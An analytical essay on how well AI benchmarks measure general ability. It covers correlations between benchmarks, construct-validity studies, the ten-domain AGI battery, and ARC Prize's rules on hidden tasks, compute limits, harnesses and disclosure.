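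The correlations between benchmarks also weaken the argument by Chen and colleagues in *Nature* that evidence of intelligence accumulates over many tests. Krakauer calculates the effective number of dimensions in a set of tests as (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance that one component accounts for. His five benchmarks have about 1.2 effective dimensions, while five human tests with correlations of 0.4 would have about 3. A model's fifth good score therefore adds much less evidence than a person's fifth, because the model's first four scores nearly determine it.

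### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

In a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues examined whether benchmarks with different names measure different things. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 test capabilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and summarization, and 39 test safety properties, such as social bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, then dropped four on which the models barely differed and four with formatting problems.

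The study ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks and calculated how well every pair of rankings agreed. Rankings from benchmarks of the same concept should agree strongly (convergent validity), and more strongly than rankings from benchmarks of different concepts (discriminant validity).

The capability benchmarks passed the first check and mostly failed the second. Two reasoning benchmarks usually rank models in much the same order, but a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agree just as well. Only the summarization benchmarks were distinct from the rest. Many safety benchmarks failed even the first check. Benchmarks for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content often had near-zero or negative correlations with others of the same kind, so a model that looks unbiased on one test may look biased on the next. A word like "bias" may cover several unrelated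 things, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these tests are badly made.

They then repeated the analysis with individual answers. In the statistical model they used, a system with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − θ)).

For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, first assuming that each system had a single ability across both benchmarks and then assuming that it had a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by the chance that a correct answer receives a higher predicted probability of being correct than an incorrect answer does. This score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

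If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities, estimating them separately should have improved the prediction a good deal. The average improvement was only 0.011, less than the 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a distinction where one exists, since separate estimates improved the prediction by 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusal of harmful requests and the other tested over-refusal, the refusal of harmless ones. Models that do well on the first tend to do badly on the second.

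A test's format also mattered, sometimes more than its subject. In a regression predicting how strongly pairs of benchmarks correlate, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a score format, such as multiple choice, and 0.138 for sharing a concept. Benchmarks graded by another language model formed their own group, whatever they were supposed to measure. Part of a model's apparent ability at a subject may therefore be an ability to write answers that a certain kind of grader scores highly.

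BBQ, a popular benchmark for social bias, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. In one example, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

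Desai and colleagues caution that they did not control for a general ability that may raise scores on all the capability benchmarks at once. Reasoning and knowledge could be quite different and still be hard to separate in these data, just as foot size and vocabulary rise together in primary school children. The study does show that a high score on a reasoning benchmark gives little reason to credit a model with reasoning in particular, whether the models have one broad ability or several that grew together.

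### Predicting performance outside the test

The benchmarks that attract the boldest claims may predict everyday usefulness rather poorly. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with results on LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. The two rankings differed significantly. ARC scores were also of little use in predicting performance on tasks such as extracting names from text or answering programming questions. Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure generality rather than intelligence, and they define generality as average performance over a range of tasks.

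ARC's disagreement with LMArena is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may vote for an answer for its tone rather than its correctness. The relation between ARC and usefulness has also changed, since the two began to rise together only when reasoning models appeared. Still, anyone who proposes ARC as a measure of general ability should be able to say which practical tasks it predicts.

Even a near-perfect correlation would show only how the models rank, not how well any of them does. If three models score 90%, 95% and 99% on puzzles and 20%, 30% and 40% on office work, the correlation is above 0.99, but the best model still fails at most of the office work. Wu (2026), in the Chinese article *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as the real arrival of AGI?"), points to a similar gap in GPT-6 Astra's results. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 59.3% on Agents'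 Last Exam, a test of complex professional work. Wu infers that AI does best where the rules are clear and the answers are easy to check. Wu may well be right, but percentages from different tests aren't on a common scale, so 59% on one may be harder to get than 98% on another.

Reynolds argues that a chain of two well-supported inferences is not automatically well supported. A company might reason that because a model scores highly on legal questions and lawyers will check its work, the final documents will be reliable. In one of his examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. Both findings can be true even if the product overlooks a decisive case in one out of five requests, because neither study measured that error.

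Combining a study of how benchmark scores predict draft quality with a study of how many defects reviewers catch can give a wrong prediction, even if both concern the same drafts. Suppose a high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts in 100, a low-scoring one produces 40, and reviewers catch 45 of the 50, or 90%. Applying that rate to each system predicts that one defective document from the high-scoring system and four from the low-scoring one will get through. But the high-scoring system might mostly leave things out, which reviewers find hard to notice, while the low-scoring one invents citations that anyone can check. Reviewers might then catch 7 of the 10 and 38 of the 40, leaving three defective documents from the high-scoring system and two from the low-scoring one, so the scores would rank the finished documents in the wrong order even though they ranked the drafts correctly.

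There is evidence that such gaps matter. Makers of legal research software advertised that it was free of hallucinations (invented or false content) because it drew on trusted databases. Reynolds reports that when Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

A law firm can avoid most of this by trying the software on a sample of its own requests and checking the finished documents. Reynolds calls this "replacement", because the firm no longer needs the benchmark to make its decision. The test doesn't confirm the broader claim based on the benchmark. This is the strongest form of the view that only performance counts, and it works because the firm only needs to know about one kind of work.

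### Ten domains instead of one test

If a test is too narrow to support a claim about general ability, the obvious remedy is a broader test. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. The model has the general factor, *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. The definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

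| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, and working memory (50 points together) | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, and the current one gives 57%. A third of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. On their website, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for these two models. Both are older than GPT-6 Astra and its rivals, so the 57% score is weak evidence about current systems. In a note to Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Hendrycks's co-author Adam Khoja put the chance of a score of 95% or more at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

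The profile of domain scores is more informative than the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets excellence in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. GPT-5's zero for storing new long-term memories lowers its total by only 10 points, but multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would make the total zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile. They also warn that developers can cover up a weak domain with a strong one, for instance by giving a model without long-term memory a huge amount of text to reread each time.

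A test battery designed for humans can also undervalue a machine. In one of the speed tests, the test-taker uses a mouse to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. Few people would conclude from a low score on this test that a system lacked general intelligence.

### Whether breadth is enough

A ten-domain battery would exclude most of the narrow systems that have done well on earlier tests. Deep Blue, VARC and AlexNot (Case and Danger's rule-searching program) would all score close to zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also credits the battery with taking its domains from a pre-existing theory, so that nobody can drop the ones a favoured system fails.

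The same paper notes that breadth means coverage of the ten domains, and that the definition does not require success under new conditions. A developer who knows the list can prepare for each domain in turn. This might cost ten times as much as preparing for one, which would not stop a large company. If examiners instead chose the ten domains from a very large number of possible ones after the system was finished, a developer who had prepared for half of them would have about one chance in a thousand of having covered all ten.

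Hendrycks and colleagues know that companies sometimes train on questions very similar to those in a test. Their main defence is to define each domain by a description of the task and to treat any particular set of questions only as an example. Examiners can therefore use new questions or reword old ones, although rewording leaves much of the advantage of earlier exposure in place. This protects the battery against memorised answers better than a fixed benchmark would, but because the descriptions are public, developers can still train specifically for rhythm tests or mental rotation.

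Reynolds makes a more general objection. Good results in law, mathematics, programming and spatial puzzles are equally consistent with a system having general ability and with it succeeding wherever tasks are short, the format is familiar and the training data contained something similar. Both explanations predict the same scores on the battery but different results elsewhere, so a long task in an unfamiliar setting might help decide between them, while an eleventh domain with short tasks in a familiar format would not.

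The battery also relies on correlations found in people. Asking someone to repeat a string of digits tells a psychologist something about that person's general working memory, because people who do this well tend to do well at related tasks. A tape recorder would repeat the digits perfectly, but nobody would conclude that it has a good working memory. Whether a short test can represent a whole domain in language models has to be established separately, and the evidence so far is not encouraging. Reynolds notes that Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor but could not interpret the four narrower factors beneath it.

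Someone who defines AGI by performance can reasonably answer that a system able to do new tasks in all ten domains would have impressive breadth, however its makers achieved it. That seems right for those ten domains. But the score would not show how well the system would handle an eleventh domain or how much preparation it would need, which is what matters if AGI is defined by the ability to learn.

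### What correlations cannot detect

Correlations are most useful to people who don't need to know why they hold. If a benchmark has ranked past models in the same order as their performance at some job, an employer can use it to choose a new model, as long as that model resembles the earlier ones and its developer hasn't started training for the benchmark.

Correlations also cannot show how a score came about. If every developer trained on a benchmark's questions and every score rose by 20 points, the models' ranking, the benchmark's correlations with other benchmarks and the common factor would all stay the same, even though the scores would now exaggerate what the models could do.

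Preparation by a single developer is easier to notice. A model that ranks first on one benchmark and thirtieth on several similar ones deserves a closer look, though it may really be better at what that benchmark tests. A developer who prepares for all the benchmarks in the comparison will not produce this pattern.

Answers to individual questions contain more information than total scores. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, so total scores typically moved by less than one percentage point, even though scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should routinely publish results for individual questions, and presents an archive of 10.7 million answers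 from 444 models. Researchers can use such data to find faulty questions, or to notice that a model gets difficult questions right while failing easier ones of the same kind, but they would still have to ask the developer what the model had trained on.

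## Proposed constraints on evaluation

An examiner who cannot find out afterwards how a developer prepared a model can try to limit the preparation in advance. After proposing a formula for intelligence in 2019, Chollet gave a checklist for benchmarks meant to measure it. Competition organisers have since tried most of the rules the checklist implies, and each kind of rule blocks some shortcuts but leaves others open.

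### Chollet's checklist

Chollet thinks a benchmark's designers should state which tasks it covers and how well its scores predict success at them. They can check this by comparing scores with results on real work. The benchmark should also be reliable, so that two teams testing the same system reach the same conclusion. The test tasks should be new to both the system and its developers, and the designers should state how much those tasks differ from anything a system could have practised.

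The other items concern the practice and knowledge a system brings to the test. Designers should control how much practice it gets, so that nobody can reach a high score just by using unlimited training data, and they should avoid tasks for which a computer can generate new examples at will. They should also list all the knowledge the test assumes. To be fair to both people and machines, the test should assume only knowledge that people have and require no more practice than a person could get.

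Under these conditions, comparing a person with a machine is simple in principle. The examiner picks a level of skill that both can reach and checks which needs less experience to reach it. Chollet does not think that comparing their best scores compares their intelligence.

Chollet tried to follow the list himself with ARC, but it met only some of the items. He hid the test tasks and named the knowledge they assume. But anyone can write software that produces coloured-grid puzzles, so developers could practise on as many as they liked. He also did not show what ARC scores predict, and Dhar and colleagues later found that they predicted results on ordinary language tasks poorly.

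### Hidden and dissimilar tasks

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes two kinds of overfitting to a benchmark. Task-specific overfitting means preparing for the specific games used in the test. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing for that kind of game in general, for instance by training a model on similar generated games or writing strategies into its harness.

Hiding the games prevents the first kind. To hinder the second, the Foundation gave most of the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones and published far fewer examples. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The hidden games still have the same grid size, controls and level structure as the public ones, so a developer can practise those. This is hard to avoid because the organisers have to publish some format before anyone can connect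 a system to the test.

Good hidden tasks are expensive to make. The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people to arrive at its 135. At the minimum fee of $115 a session, the testers cost about $56,000, not counting their bonuses or the designers' wages.

Hidden tasks also become less secure with use. To test a commercial model, the examiner has to send the questions to the company's servers and trust the company's promise not to keep them.

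### Fixed amounts of practice

BabyLM, an annual competition for language models that began in 2023, limits how much text a model may learn from. Leading commercial models train on trillions of words. Entrants in BabyLM's main track get 100 million, roughly as many as a child has heard by early adolescence, and those in a smaller track get 10 million.

A model can train on the same words many times, even when the number of words is limited. After the 2024 competition, the organisers found that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher, and in 2025 they capped training at ten passes through the data. The source of the words matters too. If a large commercial model wrote the 100 million words with the test in mind, a model trained on them could gain a good deal of what the commercial model had learned from trillions of words.

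MineRL, a series of competitions that began in 2019, set a similar limit for programs that learn by trial and error. Programs had to obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires making a long series of tools first. Each program could take at most 8 million steps in the game, or about four and a half days of play, compared with the 45,000 years of Dota 2 that OpenAI Five played. The organisers enforced the limit by retraining the finalists' programs from scratch on their own computers. They also changed the game's textures so that rules hand-coded for the original ones would fail. But entrants also received more than 60 million steps of recorded human play, which did not count toward the limit.

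In 2021, the organisers added a track that allowed any method because they worried that the rules were putting off newcomers. Entrants on that track obtained a diamond, while those on the restricted track made progress with more general methods. Both tracks had the same goal, so knowing only that a program had found a diamond would not reveal the difference in methods that the competition was set up to study.

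Nobody is going to retrain a leading commercial model from scratch for a test, but an examiner can control how much the model practises during one. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) describes EBR-bench, an Epoch AI test in which an already trained model plays the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over the ten games, and they improved almost as much as people do. Measuring improvement gives a model no direct credit for being good at the game from the start. However, a developer could prepare a model for the test by training it on many other board games in runs of ten.

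### Hardware, computation and the internet

The Kaggle competitions for ARC run every entry on the same hardware. In 2025, ARC Prize valued the computing for one entry at about $50, or roughly 20 cents for each of the 240 hidden puzzles. In 2026, Frieder had four graphics processors for twelve hours, or about 12 minutes of one processor per puzzle. Entries also run without internet access under ARC Prize's rules, so they cannot call a commercial model or send the hidden puzzles to anyone.

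These limits apply only to the run itself. Frieder's entry used a language model with 176 billion parameters that its developers had trained before the contest without such limits. The top three entries for the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, which ARC Prize awarded for work up to June 2026, also ran open models that companies had already trained. According to Faisal, one entry that started from scratch, with a network of only 76 million parameters, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is well above the previous year's winning score but far below Frieder's 87.22% on the same leaderboard. The two entries differ in many other ways, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

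A tight limit on computation can even reward hand-coded knowledge. AlexNot spends 30 seconds and $0.000035 on each puzzle, over 5,000 times less than the 2025 competition entries with similar scores. Case and Danger guide its search with ready-made detectors for the kinds of patterns that Core Knowledge theory describes, so the program has less to infer.

Counting computation precisely is also difficult. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes the rules of a contest about neural networks, not Chollet's ARC puzzles. The contest limits how many operations each program can use, and special software counts them. In the first phase, entrants could compute outside that software, but this counted against their limit. In the second, the organisers prohibited this and allowed at most 0.4 seconds of leftover running time, presumably to stop anyone from hiding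 computation in it.

When an examiner can't impose a limit, the next best option is to publish the cost, as ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* does by plotting scores against cost per task. Knowing the cost can change how readers interpret a score. Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, but Chollet and colleagues report that it also raised the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31. They also describe an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the Deep Think version used 138,000.

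Price is only a rough measure of computation, since companies can change their prices. Comparing it with a human cost is harder, because the result depends on how the human cost is measured. Based on the testers' fees, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about 27 times as much per game as a person. But ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a tester's brain used on one game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, and by that measure the run cost half a million times as much.

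### Limits on attempts

ARC Prize allows two answers per grid. This prevents a system from submitting a long list of guesses, but it can still generate thousands of candidates internally, check them against the example pairs and submit the best two. OpenAI's o3 preview used 1,024 samples per task under a similar limit.

Teams can also raise their best score by chance if they submit many entries. Suppose each version of a program has a 50% chance of solving each of 120 hidden puzzles. The best of ten versions will score about 57% on average, and the best of fifty will score about 60%, although no version is better than the others. AIcrowd cut the daily submission limit from 50 to 10 between its two phases, which in this example would still leave about seven of the ten points gained by luck.

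Testing entries on a fresh set of questions removes any advantage gained by tuning them to leaderboard scores. In ARC Prize's 2025 competition, the live leaderboard showed scores on one hidden set. The organizers reported final scores only once, on another set, after entries had closed. Teams had to publish their code before they learned their final scores.

### From one harness to two

When the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it gave every model the same brief instructions and no tools. It reasoned that a future AGI should not need "task-specific external handholding", and that the official score should not measure how much human intelligence had gone into an ARC-specific system.

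The trouble with such a rule is that the boundary between a model and its harness keeps changing. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as outside software around GPT-3 before OpenAI built it into its o1 model. The paper also concedes that a company can run tools behind its own interface, where the examiner cannot see them.

In July 2026, after OpenAI had restored GPT-5.6 Sol's memory and published the higher score, Chollet proposed a different limit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. But he accepted general-purpose settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all users of its API (the interface through which other software uses a model) could switch on. Chollet acknowledged that letting companies use different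 settings could make the comparison less equal, but he thought this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

This distinction is sensible because it depends on what a feature is for, not how much it helps. It works well for memory and summarising, but is harder to apply to a coding agent such as NVIDIA's AVO, which was originally meant to speed up software and turned out to be extremely good at these games. A company could also develop a feature with ARC-AGI-3 in mind, sell it to everybody, and call it general-purpose.

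In September, after testing Astra, ARC Prize decided to publish separately labelled scores for its Standard harness and its Provider Adapter. Publishing both seems right, because a researcher comparing models needs to test them all under the same conditions, while a customer will use whatever features the model's provider supplies.

### Scoring by actions

ARC-AGI-3 also limits a resource by scoring systems on how many moves they make compared with a human baseline. The Foundation chose moves to stand in for resources including data, time, computation and risk. Moves are easy to count for both people and machines, and counting them penalises systems that try everything. In a 2025 preview competition, the two best entries explored as many moves as they could, and the winner scored 12.58%. The Foundation now stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level,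 by which point finishing the level would earn it at most 4%.

The number of moves, however, is a poor measure of computation, because reasoning and tool calls don't count as moves. A model with a code tool could write a simulation of the game, practise on it a million times and then make ten perfect moves. It is debatable whether this is a shortcut, since people also rehearse moves in their heads, and the test is largely meant to measure the ability to work out an accurate model of the game from a few observations. Training on thousands of similar games beforehand is more clearly a shortcut, and the scoring rule doesn't account for that either.

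| Constraint | Shortcut it blocks | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tasks | Memorising the answers | Training on generated lookalikes |
| Dissimilar hidden tasks | Most training on lookalikes | Practising the shared format |
| Fixed training data | Unlimited practice | Extra computation on the same data |
| Fixed hardware, no internet | Enormous searches, help from commercial models | Expensive pretraining, hand-coded knowledge |
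| Published cost | Concealing an expensive run | Unreported spending on training |
| Few attempts | Submitting many guesses | Trying many answers internally |
| Common harness | Software tailored to the test | Tools behind the company's interface |
| Scoring by actions | Trying every move | Computation between moves, pretraining |

Examiners can combine these rules, but the remaining gap is nearly always in how models are trained. Only a rule that fixes the training data addresses this gap directly, and it is the one rule nobody can currently impose on the largest commercial models.

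### ARC Prize's current testing policy

The ARC Prize Foundation verifies scores because companies were announcing their own for product launches and to raise money. According to the Foundation, companies often used different data and prompts, so nobody could compare the scores properly.

Under its policy as of November 2026, ARC Prize tests commercial models on semi-private tasks and requires the companies that make them to agree not to retain any data. It enables no tools unless it says otherwise, and it rules out web search, which could leak the tasks. It publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. For ARC-AGI-3, it also publishes replays of the runs.

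Commercial models qualify only if their API brings in more than $10 million a month. The idea is that a company with so many customers has to make its model good at many things rather than specialise in ARC. That is a reasonable guess about incentives, but a large company can do both. Google's Gemini 3, for example, recognised ARC's colour code.

Running each test only once saves the Foundation money, but it doesn't show how much the score would change on a second run. Chollet's requirement of reliability seems to call for that information. The policy also caps the cost of each run at $10,000, yet all twelve published Astra runs cost more, the cheapest by over $7,000. Either the Foundation made an exception or the policy text is out of date.

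To detect leaks, the Foundation watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have become too familiar. This check is now of little use for ARC-AGI-3, because leading systems score close to 100% on both sets, so the gap will be small whether or not tasks have leaked. The Foundation's other defence is to replace the whole benchmark about once a year.

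Outside teams can also ask for verification. They have to publish their code, finish within 12 hours and spend no more than $10,000 on running the system, but there is no limit on what their models cost to train. The Foundation accepts a score only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 points of each other for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point margin looks too strict, because a system with an even chance of solving each of 120 hidden puzzles would score more than 3 points away from 50% about half the time by luck alone.

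Everyone else can post results on a community leaderboard. The Foundation does not normally verify these results and warns against reading them as evidence of progress toward AGI.

The Foundation takes donations from AI companies, including some whose models it tests. Under the policy, donors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over results, and staff with a personal interest in a company must withdraw from decisions about it. Three academics review the policy but do not check every result. One of them is Melanie Mitchell, whose team studied the rules behind models' correct grids.

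### The case against restricting methods

Customers use models with tools, memory and everything the models learned in training, so a score obtained without these can describe a system that nobody uses. This objection is decisive for someone choosing a product, who should test the whole product on the work it will do. But schools still give arithmetic tests without calculators, because teachers want to know what pupils can do unaided. The objection is stronger when a rule removes something by accident. ARC Prize did not intend to test how well Sol plays without memory, and a restricted score is useful only if the examiner has checked that the restriction removes what it was meant to remove.

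The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. If he is right, a test that restricts computation will favour approaches that researchers later abandon.

Sutton was explaining which methods win, however, and a win on one task does not show what else the system can do. The search that beat Kasparov is one of his examples of success, and also the standard example of a high score without general ability. He and Chollet largely agree in distrusting hand-coded knowledge, and the ARC-AGI-3 competition provides some support for them. Tufa Labs, which won the first milestone prize, told ARC Prize that hand-made tools had made its model play worse, and that its gains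 came from better base models and from showing the model pictures of the board.

Sutton's argument counts against a fixed cap on computation. A tight cap gives an advantage to programs like AlexNot, whose designers have done some of the work beforehand, and any cap that seems generous now will probably look tiny in five years. Examiners could instead publish each system's score at several levels of computation. Readers could then see whether a system does well with modest resources or only with enormous ones, and nobody would have to set a cap in advance.

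Rules about training data are hard to enforce because outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's training data. A company could break such a rule without anyone noticing, which would put honest competitors at a disadvantage. This is a good reason to prefer rules that an examiner can enforce without the company's help. A task written after a model's training has ended cannot be in its training data, but similar tasks can be, so the examiner also needs to make the new tasks different in kind. For small models, organisers can retrain the program themselves, as MineRL did.

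These tests don't restrict people's prior experience either. ARC Prize recruited members of the public without selecting them for puzzle-solving experience, but some of them may have played video games for twenty years. Such a person expects pressing a key to move something and later levels to build on earlier ones. These habits may help even though the designers avoided resemblances to existing games. They go beyond Core Knowledge, which children normally have before the age of four and which Chollet says is all the test assumes.

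Comparing people and machines can be informative even if their histories differ, as long as the examiner records the important differences. ARC Prize could ask its testers how much they play video games and publish separate baselines for gamers and everyone else. It would need to recruit many more people to do this, because each game has only about ten testers, and sometimes only two of them finish.

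### Free methods with full disclosure

Examiners could also allow any method but require developers to disclose what they did. Developers would state whether the model had trained on the public tasks or similar ones, and roughly how many. They would also publish the harness, the cost and the number of runs, including discarded ones. This would exclude no useful system and would let readers apply their own definition of intelligence. Readers who define it by learning would check the disclosure before the score, though those who care only about performance could ignore most of it.

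Disclosure works best when it includes the code. All prize-winners in the ARC competitions must publish theirs, so other people can run an entry with parts removed. The second-placed entry for the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, by a competitor called Reki, has switches for individual features so anyone can measure what each one adds. The third-placed entry included software for generating several possible moves and choosing between them, but ARC Prize reports that its best run had all the extra components turned off. Someone who had read only a description of the entry might have credited those components for the result.

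A statement about training data is less useful, because an outsider can't rerun the training without the data. For example, OpenAI stated that the o3 preview had trained on ARC tasks, but outsiders couldn't tell from this how much the training had helped. Companies also regard their training data as a trade secret and would probably resist giving details.

Another weakness is that people repeat scores without the conditions, as some news reports did with Astra's 99.9% despite OpenAI's footnote. If every model has to take the test under the same conditions, readers who skip the footnotes will at least be comparing scores obtained in the same way.

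The most practical approach is probably to require one run under fixed conditions, let developers add others, and state the conditions next to each score. ARC Prize's two harnesses come close to this, but neither score comes with information about training. ARC Prize could ask each company for a signed statement on whether it had trained the model on games made to resemble ARC-AGI-3. It could not verify the answer, but its policy already allows it to permanently bar anyone who targets its hidden tasks and remove their results, and it could apply the same penalty to a false statement.
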